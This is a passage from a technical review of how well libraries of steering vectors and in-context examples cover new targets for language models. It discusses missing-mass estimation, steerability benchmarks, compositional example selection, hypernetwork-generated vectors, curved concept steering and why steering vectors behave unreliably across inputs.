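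The hull of the raw activations is almost useless for measuring the coverage of a library of steering vectors. The hull of 200 exemplars has at most 199 dimensions, while the activation space of Llama 2 7B Chat has 4,096, so practically any new target lies outside the hull. A hull may be more useful for whole groups of data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) treats each training domain as a point and counts any mixture of those domains as inside the hull, regardless of how many numbers describe a single input.

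### Estimating unseen types

Some targets have no obvious coordinates, but people can still sort them into types, such as date arithmetic, film reviews or advice on tenancy. In that case one can estimate how often a request of an entirely new type will arrive. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls this probability the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of it is

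missing mass ≈ N₁/N

where N is the number of sampled requests and N₁ is the number whose type occurs exactly once in the sample. If 40 of 200 requests are the only ones of their type, about 20% of future requests will be of a type not yet seen. To see why, set one of the 200 requests aside at random. Its type is missing from the other 199 exactly when it was the only one of its type, and the chance of that is 40 in 200.

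If the builder put an exemplar of every type in the sample into the library, about 20% of future requests will be of a type the library doesn't contain. If the library existed before the sample, the builder can instead count how many of the sampled requests belong to a type it contains.

The estimate is rough for a sample this small. Its worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/N, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), so the typical error for 200 requests is up to 5.5 percentage points. An inequality in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a much looser guarantee that the true share is within 36 percentage points of the estimate with 95% probability, so it could be anything from 0% to 56%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) reports that researchers have also used the method to estimate how many facts a model has memorised but not yet produced,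 and describes the method's variance as extremely high.

Good–Turing also assumes that the requests are independent draws from the same source as future ones. This assumption failed for the Slovenian grid, where switching patterns came in bursts that mostly lasted a few hours and rarely returned. Of the grid's 4,393 recorded states, 1,049 had a pattern that occurred only once, so Good–Turing would put the chance that the next state has a new pattern at 24%. But after each of the nine cutoff dates that Cerar and colleagues tried, at least 97% of later states had a pattern missing from the earlier archive.

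The estimate also depends on how finely one divides requests into types. The missing mass is zero if all 200 requests count as "questions", but it may be close to 100% if every distinct wording is its own type. Because the estimate weights types by how often people request them, a rare type barely affects it, even if a failure there would matter a great deal.

### A goal space that gives rare requests equal weight

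In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) instead built a space of possible goals and sampled it evenly. Their reason was that users often ask for a text to be more formal and longer, but seldom more formal and shorter, so a benchmark built from chat logs would contain few requests of the second kind.

The space has four attributes, each measured with a simple formula: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Reading difficulty, for example, depends on words per sentence and syllables per word. Chang and colleagues scaled each attribute to run from 0 to 1 across the middle 95% of 8,303 texts from news articles, novels, social media and television recaps. For length, 0 means 78 words and 1 means 1,509 words.

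They then chose 64 source texts, weighting the selection so that unusual texts had a fair chance of being chosen, and gave each text 32 goals, for a total of 2,048. Each goal changed three attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and left the fourth unchanged. A template turned each goal into a request, such as to make the text "slightly" longer or "much" more formal.

The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the model's rewrite in this space. Chang and colleagues divide it into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a fraction of the change requested. Side effects are the movement at right angles to that direction, as a fraction of the total movement.

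In an example with two attributes, a user wants to raise a text's reading difficulty from 0.2 to 0.6 while keeping its formality at 0.5. The model produces a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.8. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, because the model made three quarters of the requested change in difficulty. The text moved by √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 in all, and the unrequested change in formality was 0.3, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71.

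Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model in the main comparison, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing levels at random. Its median side-effect score was 0.718, so a large part of the change was unrequested. Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects hardly improved with size in any of the model families, which date from 2023 to 2025.

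Llama 3.3 70B did worse on rare combinations. Its median error was 0.404 when the request moved reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. Texts that are hard to read tend to be formal, and the model tended to raise both even when the user asked for only one. This is evidence that the attributes interact, so showing each level separately would not cover the combinations. Unusual source texts made little difference, as results were similar when Chang and colleagues sampled the texts without weighting.

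Prompting did little to solve the problem. Chang and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to leave everything else unchanged, asked it to explain its edits first, and gave it specific instructions for making them. The best of these prompts reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but large side effects remained.

Sampling several rewrites and keeping the one with the smallest error worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than the 0.429 of the much stronger GPT-4.1 with one attempt. Errors kept falling up to 128 attempts, though each doubling reduced the median by at most 0.031. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did. Finding them required a formula to score each attempt against the goal, and many targets have no such formula.

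Chang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a simpler version of the task with two attributes. The mean steering error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, below the 0.210 from the best of 128 attempts without training. The mean side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. But the score before training was misleadingly low, because the model had copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects.

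### Who chooses the attributes and the distance

Chang and colleagues call their choice of measures "illustrative, not normative". They picked formulas because anyone can check them, but a formula may not capture what a user means. Their formality score counts parts of speech, so adding adverbs and interjections can lower it, and slang affects it only by changing those counts. When they asked a language model to judge which of two versions ranked higher on an attribute, its judgments matched the formulas in 67% of cases for vocabulary and 84% for length. The space leaves out politeness, accuracy and tone. The goals are spread evenly, but dividing each of the four attributes into five levels would give 625 cells, and the 64 source texts could occupy at most about 10% of them.

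Other benchmarks take their concepts from the output of a tool. AxBench, a widely used test of steering methods, uses descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into simpler components. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises this list for not being organised by domain or level of detail, and offers an alternative that sorts behaviours into domains, each with three levels of specificity. A library that covers all 500 AxBench concepts covers a sample of what the autoencoder found, which may differ greatly from what users or evaluators need.

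Measured coverage also depends on the criterion for success. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted and tuned steering methods in English, then tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The steered concept often appeared as strongly as in English, but the answers were less fluent and less relevant to the request. The English examples therefore covered the other languages fairly well if success only requires the concept to appear, but less well if the answer must also be good.

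The choice of distance measure matters just as much. ELICIT's trained retriever was far better than plain vector similarity at matching questions to stored tasks, so a target that looks remote by one of these measures may look close by the other. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found a similar conflict with images. The test images farthest from the training data in pixel values were mostly very dark or very bright, while those farthest in a network's internal features seemed to have little in common with the training examples.

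An evaluator can choose between distance measures by checking which best predicts success on targets with known results, but that choice may not carry over to other targets. Cerar and colleagues tested several measures of how well the archive supported an estimate, and none predicted error best on both grids.

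## What happens when the target lies outside the library?

Steering toward a target outside the library can have no effect, help less than examples of the target would (partial transfer), or make the model perform worse than it does without steering (harm). To tell these outcomes apart, evaluators need a score without steering and, ideally, a score with examples of the target. They also need to check that the system intervened at all.

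### A library with only mathematics

Wang and colleagues gave ELICIT a library of only mathematics vectors and tested it on all five groups of tasks. Mistral 7B's mathematics score rose from 2.6% to 21.3%. Its reasoning score went from 22.3% to 22.4%, and its scores in the other groups also stayed about the same.

The threshold almost always kept ELICIT from applying mathematics vectors to other tasks, so the flat scores on those tasks don't show that the vectors have no effect there. ELICIT selected an average of 9.8 vectors per mathematics question, 0.1 per reasoning question and 0.0 per question in the other groups. In one exception, ELICIT applied ten vectors from a mathematics test to a science question about balancing a chemical equation, and Mistral switched from a wrong option to the right one.

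When Wang and colleagues forced the vectors onto every query, scores fell in language understanding and general knowledge, as described earlier, but rose in reasoning (from 27.4% to 31.4%) and safety (from 42.2% to 53.1%). The mathematics vectors probably helped with questions about stereotypes and everyday ethics because those tests also ask for a brief answer in a fixed form, which the vectors may encourage whatever the subject.

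Answer format probably explains much of the gain in mathematics too, since guessing alone scores about 15% there. If Mistral knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest, its score would be

k + 0.15(1 − k)

Setting this equal to 21.3% gives k ≈ 7%. Turning unusable replies into guesses would alone have raised the score from 2.6% to about 15%, two thirds of the gain. Even the remaining third need not come from the vectors, since the unaided model may have been able to produce those answers but not in a usable form. Mistral reached only 23.7% with 16 solved examples in the prompt, so the vectors had little mathematical ability to bring out.

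Changing the prompt's wording had a similar effect. With no instruction before the question, Llama 3 8B averaged 10.2% on the test, and 0.0% in mathematics. With a sentence or two describing the task and the required answer format, it averaged 31.2%, and 14.0% in mathematics, which is about what guessing would give. One could remove the effect of format by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the permitted answers with and without steering.

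### Five tasks missing from the library

Wang and colleagues also tested ELICIT's full library on five tasks outside it. Llama 3 8B's average rose from 39.9% to 45.6%, but results varied greatly from task to task.

| Missing task | Closest tasks in the library | No examples | ELICIT | 16 retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence acceptable English? (GLUE CoLA) | Three other GLUE tasks, which ask different questions | 72.0% | 63.4% | 55.4% |
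| Religious bias (BBQ Religion) | The same test for age (BBQ Age) | 38.6% | 45.0% | 64.6% |
| Algebra problems (DeepMind) | Two mathematics tests | 17.5% | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| School psychology (MMLU) | Several multiple-choice knowledge tests | 54.2% | 70.0% | 83.0% |
| Working out the order of five objects (BIG-Bench Hard) | Four other BIG-Bench Hard tasks | 17.1% | 25.7% | 48.3% |

Most of these tasks have close relatives in the library. BBQ Religion and BBQ Age, for example, come from the same benchmark and differ mainly in the group the questions concern. With the mathematics-only library, the retriever selected an average of 9.9 vectors for each algebra problem, about as many as for the tests the library contained. All five tasks have short answers from a fixed set, and none requires something the library lacks, such as an essay or a working program. The experiment therefore supports the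 claim that steering can work on tasks similar to those in the library, but it did not test tasks that are very different.

The four gains are cases of partial transfer. On these tasks, the vectors produced 25% to 55% of the improvement that retrieved examples did. Wang and colleagues say the retrieved examples came from the pool used to build the library, so these too should have come from other tasks. The retrieved examples also helped more than the vectors on tasks in the library.

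Gains also have to be compared with chance. The questions about ordering five objects have five options, so 25.7% is only a little better than the 20% expected from guessing. The psychology questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The rise from 54.2% to 70.0% starts far above that and is better evidence that steering brought out knowledge the model already had.

Steering lowered the CoLA score in all four models tested, but it's unclear what the models lost. About 70% of the sentences in CoLA are acceptable, so a model that always answered "yes" would score about 70%. Llama's unaided 72.0% may therefore reflect very little judgement about grammar, and the drop to 63.4% may mean that steering made it answer "no" more often. In the version of the test without instructions, ELICIT raised Llama's score on BBQ Religion from 5.3% to 24.3%, but its score on CoLA only from 0.7% to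 1.3%. The vectors apparently conveyed how to answer questions much like those in the library, but almost nothing about a new kind of task.

### What a set of examples can reveal

With real tasks, it's hard to say how much information the stored examples contain about a missing target, but an artificial task lets us calculate it exactly. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on linear functions of 20 numbers. Such a function works like a shopping bill, where the inputs are quantities of 20 goods and the output is the total. The prices are unknown and differ from prompt to prompt. Each prompt lists several baskets with their totals, then one basket without a total for the network to predict. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the network's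 error after 40 examples was 0.0006.

Garg and colleagues then moved the last basket away from the examples. In one test, all the examples had the same pattern of positive and negative quantities, as if every shopper had bought apples and returned pears. The last basket almost always had a different pattern and so lay outside the convex hull of the examples, yet the error after 40 examples was still only 0.004. The examples were enough to work out the prices, which can be used to total any basket.

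In another test, the examples contained no relevant information. The simplest case is a set of baskets with only apples, followed by a basket with only pears. The network's answers were close to zero, which is the best possible guess when prices are as likely to be negative as positive. In an intermediate case, with 10 examples for 20 goods, the examples determine some combinations of prices but not others, and the network's answers closely followed the part that the examples determined.

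In this setting, the network's accuracy depended on whether the examples determined the answer, not on how close they were to the query. It also depended on the network's training. When Garg and colleagues tripled all the quantities, taking them well beyond the usual range in training, the error after 40 examples rose to 0.58, although the examples still determined the prices. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a related limit, in which training on many similar tasks can produce a specialised solution that works only for new tasks of the same kind.

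### Building a target from its parts

A library may lack a target but contain all of its components. For example, it might show how to book a meeting with Jake and how to find out who Jake's supervisor is, but not how to book a meeting with Jake's supervisor. Handling new combinations of familiar elements is called compositional generalisation. If a model can do this, the library needs to cover only the parts, not every combination of them.

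Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, studied this with requests that a model has to translate into small computer programs. They noticed that choosing the most similar examples tends to fill the prompt with near-duplicates. For the request above, the prompt might contain many bookings with Jake and nothing about supervisors. Their main method, Cover-LS, selects examples as follows:

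1. A smaller model, trained on the stored examples, predicts a rough version of the program.
2. The method breaks this program into all its connected pieces, from single functions to large fragments, and sorts them from largest to smallest.
3. For each piece that the prompt doesn't yet contain, it adds the most similar stored example that has the piece. It then crosses off every other piece which that example also covers.
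4. It discards stored examples whose program has the same structure as one already chosen, and repeats the process until it has enough examples.

A simpler version, Cover-Utt, covers the words of the request instead of pieces of the predicted program, so it doesn't need the smaller model.

In one experiment, Levy and colleagues tested Codex, a 2022 system for writing code, on requests that all combined the structure of an organisation with the creation of calendar events. Most of the stored examples dealt with only one of these subjects, and the researchers varied how many combined both. The prompt contained up to 24 examples, and a program counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

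| How the examples were chosen | No combined examples stored | 8 stored | 32 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the request | 17.0% | 34.0% | 50.3% |
| Covering the words of the request | 35.3% | 51.0% | 69.7% |
| Covering the predicted program | 0.3% | 53.3% | 73.5% |
| Covering the correct program | 40.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |

The last row is an upper reference point, because it uses the correct program to choose the examples, which nobody has in practice. With no combined examples, Codex still wrote up to 40.7% of the programs correctly. Storing just eight combined examples raised the figure to 77.3%. Covering the parts separately therefore works to a considerable extent, but it doesn't fully replace covering the combination.

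Codex scored 0.3% with Cover-LS because the selection method failed. The smaller model had never seen a program that combined both subjects and got no such programs right, so its predictions led Cover-LS to select useless examples. Codex did far better in the neighbouring rows, with the same store of examples available. An evaluator who had tried only Cover-LS might have concluded that Codex couldn't combine the two subjects.

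Similarity to the request doesn't explain these results. With eight combined examples stored, prompts chosen for similarity contained 70.0% of the pieces of the correct program, and prompts chosen by Cover-LS contained 86.8%. The Cover-LS examples were slightly less similar to the request on average (0.47 against 0.50, where 1 means identical), but accuracy with them was 19 points higher.

Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, turned the idea into a general measure that requires no training for the task. They score a set of examples Z for a query x by

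coverage(x, Z) = Σ max c(s, z)

The sum is over the aspects s of the query, and the maximum is over the examples z in the set. The term c(s, z) measures how well example z shows aspect s. In their best version, the aspects are the query's words or word pieces, as a language model represents them in context, and c(s, z) is the similarity between s and the closest word in z.

Suppose a query has three aspects: creating a meeting, finding a manager and setting a date. Example A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 on them, its near-duplicate B scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, and example C scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The totals are 2.0 for A, 1.9 for B and 1.8 for C, so a selector that scores examples separately and picks the top two takes A and B. Counting the best score for each aspect, A and B together cover 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.0, the same as A alone, while A and C cover 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. The algorithm repeatedly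 adds the example that raises this combined total most. When no example raises it, the algorithm starts a new round of coverage, and it continues until the prompt has enough examples.

On the same calendar task, with 32 combined examples stored and eight examples in the prompt, Codex got 11.9% right when Gupta and colleagues chose examples by the usual method, whole-sentence similarity. Accuracy rose to 31.5% when they chose each example individually by word-by-word matching, and to 61.2% when they chose the examples as a set. When the test requests resembled the stored ones, choosing a set instead of individual examples raised accuracy only from 72.5% to 75.7%. Choosing a set can also lower accuracy. GPT-Neo, a small model from 2021, correctly judged the sentiment of 90.9% of film reviews with individually chosen examples, but only 61.5% with examples chosen as a set. Covering every word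 of a review may help little when the task depends on the review's overall tone. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) applies coverage to topics instead of words.

Later work shows that having all the parts in the prompt isn't always enough. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested 12 open models on pairs of simple operations marked by arbitrary symbols. For example, an asterisk before two words might mean "replace each with its opposite", and a hash sign after them might mean "swap them", so the correct response to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor". The prompts contained examples of each operation on its own and, in most cases, a few examples of the two combined.

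More combined examples helped, as expected, but more examples of the single operations usually made the models worse. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the operations, and did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of it. They apparently matched the query to whichever examples shared a symbol with it, without recognising that it called for both steps. Codex may have had an easier task, since the functions in the calendar programs have meaningful names that suggest how they fit together.

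Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps by rewriting each example of a single operation as a combined example with the other step left blank, to show where the operation belonged. This improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 models. A distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters went from 58.2% to 75.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 77.2% to 91.3%. Writing out the intermediate result in the combined examples worked about as well for Llama 3.3 (92.2%), but the DeepSeek model reached only 60.7% with this method. The study did not test the strongest models of its time or complex tasks, so current systems may need less help of this kind.

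Their theoretical analysis shows why alignment matters. Suppose each step is one of 100 possible operations, and an ideal learner should succeed with 95% confidence. A learner that treats the whole combination as one unknown task needs about 120 examples to keep its error below 10% for two steps, and about 490 for ten. If the learner knows which examples belong to which step, and any two operations differ on more than 10% of inputs, about 80 examples per step are enough for two steps and about 100 per step for ten. Examples of an operation can also be reused for other combinations that include it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a model's training data. In its framework, a long task absent from training may still be reachable if a plan breaks it into subtasks that training covered.

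### When examples make things worse

In an early experiment on examples from the wrong source, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*) replaced the examples' inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection of text, but kept the set of possible answers and the layout. They tested two models, MetaICL and GPT-J, each with two ways of computing an answer. In three of the four setups, performance fell by 3 to 16 points compared with examples whose inputs came from the right source. On multiple-choice questions, one of the GPT-J setups did significantly worse than it did with no examples.

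Performance hardly dropped in the fourth setup, where random sentences paired with random answers preserved 95% of the benefit of real examples in classification and 82% in multiple choice. Min and colleagues also found that pairing the right inputs with random answers usually lowered performance by no more than 5 points. Much of the examples' benefit in these tests therefore came from their layout, set of answers and general kind of text. Examples from a different task can supply some of these, which helps explain partial transfer. It also limits what partial transfer proves, because a model can benefit from the layout without learning anything about the new task.

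Correct examples of the right task can reduce accuracy more than irrelevant ones. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) put 32 examples of film-review sentiment in the prompt and edited some or all of them to reverse their meaning, for instance by changing "can" to "can't". They changed the labels to match, so every example was still correct, and left the test sentences unedited. With all 32 examples edited, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 66.0%, and Llama 2 7B's from 96.4% to 56.9%. Replacing the examples with neutral facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, reduced accuracy only mildly.

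Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edited examples changed the rule the models inferred. A model given many reversed sentences may start to reverse its judgement of ordinary ones. A distance measure would do little to reveal this, because the edited sentences had an average similarity of 0.92 to the originals and would count as close neighbours of the target in a library.

The problem is much smaller in newer and larger models. The edited reviews barely affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models in the study, which have 31 and 27 billion parameters. For hard logic puzzles, the researchers added irrelevant facts to the examples and shuffled their order. Llama 3.1 8B solved 53.0% of the puzzles without examples, 57.8% with clean ones and 51.9% with altered ones, so altering the examples removed their benefit. Gemma 4 31B solved 87.3%, 85.9% and 84.6% under the same three conditions.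 Even clean examples did not help that model on these puzzles, so gaps in a library of such examples would hardly matter for it.

Long prompts can also hurt performance. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that padding a prompt with more material improved performance at first, but eventually lowered it below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. This probably happened in ELICIT's comparison with retrieved examples too. On the five missing tasks, retrieved examples lowered Pythia 2.8B's average from 21.5% to 8.9%. The prompts averaged about 2,600 tokens, while Pythia was trained on texts of about 2,000, so their length may have done more damage than their content. Trying to close gaps by adding more of the library to the prompt can therefore make the results worse, even if every added example is relevant.

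## Can a method steer toward targets it has no examples of?

The systems described so far reuse stored examples or vectors. Other methods learn a general rule from examples of many targets and apply it to a target that has none. Plain instructions are the natural baseline for these methods, because a user can describe a new target without giving examples.

### Writing a vector from a description

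*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output becomes part of another network's computation. Its output is a steering vector for Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The user supplies a request, such as to explain how to sort a list of numbers, and a description of the target, such as writing in the syntax of the programming language C. The hypernetwork turns these into a vector, and the system adds it to Gemma's activations at layer 20.

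The simplest version of the hypernetwork reads only the description, so it produces the same vector for every request. A second version also reads the text of the request. The full version reads the description and Gemma's activations on the request, so it can adapt the vector to what Gemma is already computing.

The training data contain about 16,000 descriptions with 72 requests each, or roughly 1.15 million examples. Each example includes a reference answer that follows the request and fits the description, written by GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI. In each training step, the hypernetwork produces a vector, the system adds it to Gemma's activations, and the program checks what probability Gemma now gives to each token of the reference answer. The training loss is

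L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, v)

Here x is the request, v is the steering vector and yₜ is the token at position t of the reference answer. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the steered model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Training changes the hypernetwork's weights to reduce this loss and leaves Gemma's weights unchanged.

To score the results, GPT-4o-mini gives each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for following the request, for fitting the description and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

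score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. An answer with 0 on any of the three scores 0, so a vector gets no credit for producing the target if it ruins the text.

Sun and colleagues tested 500 descriptions from the training data, paired with new requests, and 500 held-out descriptions. The prompting baseline turned each description into an explicit instruction and placed it before the request.

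| Method | 2B model, descriptions in training | 2B model, held-out | 9B model, descriptions in training | 9B model, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, full version | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained separately for each target | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
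| Average difference between activations | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |

The full version therefore steered better toward targets it had no examples of than ReFT-r1 did toward targets it had examples of. The comparison uses two different sets of descriptions, but prompting did about equally well on both, so one set was probably not much harder than the other. HyperSteer scored lower on held-out descriptions, by 18% on the smaller model and 14% on the larger one. The similar prompting scores suggest that this drop comes from the lack of training on those descriptions.

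Prompting still did better on the held-out targets, and it needed no hypernetwork. A learned vector might be more useful when a model resists instructions, but the experiment did not include such a case.

The held-out score depended heavily on the number of descriptions in training. Sun and colleagues varied this number from 10 to about 16,000 and found that each doubling raised the score by roughly the same amount. Going from 1,000 descriptions to 2,000 helped about as much as going from 8,000 to 16,000. If the pattern continued, repeating the gain from the last tenfold increase would take about 160,000 descriptions.

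Training also takes less computation per description as the number of descriptions grows. On a curve that Sun and colleagues fitted to their measurements, the computation needed to match ReFT-r1's loss falls toward 88 trillion operations per description, compared with 666 trillion for each separate ReFT-r1 vector.

### How new were the held-out targets?

The descriptions in both sets are AxBench's labels for autoencoder features. Typical labels refer to legal terminology, mathematical notation, measurements or Java programming interfaces. A held-out label about employment contracts may therefore closely resemble one in the training data, such as a label about legal terms. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the range of concepts is limited and that the labels limit the concepts' quality.

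This also affects how to interpret the scaling result, because when all descriptions come from the same source, adding more tends to bring each held-out description closer to its nearest neighbour in training. Performance may have risen because the hypernetwork learned a more general rule, because it had closer examples to work from, or both. Separating these explanations would require comparing scores for held-out descriptions at different distances from the training set.

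The source also determines what kind of target the test includes. The benchmark in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tests the same general behaviour at three levels of detail. One series goes from expressing enthusiasm to celebratory emphasis to using the word "hooray". The scores combine the concept, the instruction and fluency as HyperSteer's do, but run from 0 to 4. For sentiment on Gemma 2 9B, average-difference vectors scored 2.92 at the most general level and 0.08 at the most specific. RePS, a method that trains its vectors, fell from 3.21 to 1.64. An instruction without examples scored 3.18 and 2.99 at the same two levels.

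The vectors in this comparison had 70 training examples for each concept, and the instruction had none. A vector may therefore fail to reach a target even when it has examples of that target. Success on broad themes, such as legal terminology, also does not show that a description-based method could produce an exact word or a particular sequence of steps.

### Following a curve beyond the last example

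Some targets form a natural order, such as hair that is straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily. If a library has examples of only the first three, a method can try to extrapolate to the other two. It usually does this by finding the direction from the first stage to the last known one and moving further along it, which assumes that the stages lie on a straight line.

Suppose instead that the activations for the five stages are (0, 0), (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 0), which form an arch. A straight line from the first stage to the fifth passes through (2, 0), well below the middle stage at (2, 4). Extrapolating along a straight line misses by even more, because doubling the step from the first stage to the third leads to (4, 8), while the fifth stage is at (4, 0). A parabola through the first three points passes exactly through the fifth.

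Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, looked for such curves in FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models. They recorded activations while generating images from the same random starting noise, with prompts that differed only in the stage. They measured how far the displacement to each intermediate stage departed from the direction between the two end stages, on a scale where 0 means no departure and 1 means a right angle. The values were above 0.4 for every intermediate stage and typically above 0.7. Language models can also have curved concepts. Butt and colleagues cite research in which a model's activations for the days of the week form a circle, so moving from Monday to Tuesday takes a different vector than moving from Thursday to Friday.

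Their method, KANSteer, describes a concept by a position z along a curve γ. One part of the method estimates the position of the current activation x, written e(x), and another turns any position into a point in activation space. The steering vector is the difference between two points on the curve:

v = γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

The arch above is the curve γ(z) = (z, 4z − z²). A push of α = 1 then gives the vector (1, 3) at the first stage and (1, −1) at the third. If γ is a straight line, the vector is the same everywhere and the method reduces to ordinary steering. KANSteer fits both parts by comparing the curve's predicted displacements between stages with those in the recorded activations. It adds a penalty when the estimated positions are in the wrong order.

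For the extrapolation test, Butt and colleagues fitted KANSteer and a straight direction to the first three stages, then steered to all five. The table compares the results with those of methods fitted to all five stages. The direction score measures how well the change in the image matches the change in the text, and the next column measures similarity to an image generated directly from the target prompt. FID measures how much the steered images as a group differ from images generated by prompts. The last column gives the share of the displacement in activation space that the fitted line or curve does not explain.

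| Stages used for fitting | Method | Direction score (higher is better) | Similarity to prompted image (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Unexplained displacement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Straight | 0.108 | 0.856 | 47.9 | 0.619 |
| All five | Curve | 0.170 | 0.902 | 28.6 | 0.467 |
| First three | Straight | 0.050 | 0.611 | 89.1 | 0.694 |
| First three | Curve | 0.110 | 0.741 | 61.7 | 0.547 |

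The curve did better than the straight method in both tests, but it also got worse when it had to extrapolate. With three stages, it scored about as well on direction as the straight method did with all five, although its images were less similar to the prompted ones. In one example from Butt and colleagues, the curve fitted on straight to wavy hair produced curly and coily hair, while the straight direction produced visible errors.

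These figures probably understate the difficulty of reaching the last two stages, because they average over all five, including the three used for fitting. The researchers also chose the strength for each stage by testing on separate images which setting best matched the target's text. So although the method needed no activations from the last two stages, it needed a way to recognise those stages, which someone looking for an unknown ability may not have.

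Outside the fitted range, KANSteer also has no data about how the curve bends. The flexible part of its formula drops out there, leaving a simple fixed function that gradually becomes almost straight. This may work for hair that gets steadily curlier, but it's less suited to a progression that changes abruptly. For example, the first three stages of another concept in the paper are a caterpillar, a caterpillar hanging from a twig and a chrysalis, and they contain little information about a butterfly's wings. Even when the curve was fitted to all five stages, its direction score for the finished butterfly was only 0.108, compared with 0.283 for coily hair.

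### Why one vector does not fit every input

A fixed steering vector is also a rule learned from examples. Using one assumes that the same shift will produce the target for every input, including inputs unlike those in the library. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested this assumption on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about model behaviour. They used Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages differences between opposed answers, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

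Their measure starts from the scores that a model gives to the two possible answers before it turns them into probabilities:

m = score(answer showing the behaviour) − score(other answer)

They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results, whose slope is the steerability. If m rises from −1 to 1 as the strength goes from −1 to 1, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target.

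Many vectors that worked on average had the opposite effect on some inputs, and for several behaviours on almost half of them. Part of the variation came from whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or began with "Yes" or "No", even though the training examples had equal numbers of each. An average over a test set can therefore hide many failures, and the vector may partly encode the format of the answer.

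Tan and colleagues then kept the behaviours the same but changed the instructions around the questions. For example, they took a vector from neutral prompts and applied it when the user's message discouraged the behaviour. The behaviours that were easiest to steer before the change were mostly still the easiest afterwards. The rank correlation was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, where 1 means an identical order. But on average steering worked less well, especially in Qwen.

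Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two settings, although the correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). Tan and colleagues consider this a problem because people often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do. Their experiment tests old targets in new settings, which is easier in one respect than HyperSteer's test of new targets.

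Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the examples' activations. He tested 36 of these behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 examples to make each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved about a third of all test answers in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

One good predictor was whether the individual pairs of examples agreed on a direction. Braun measured agreement by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. Suppose two pairs give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.995 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a similarity of only about 0.45 with their average, but that average is also (1, 0), so the final vector alone doesn't show how well the pairs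 agree. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

Another predictor was how well the vector's direction separates the activations of the two kinds of answers. Braun calculated this as

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √[(variance⁺ + variance⁻)/2]

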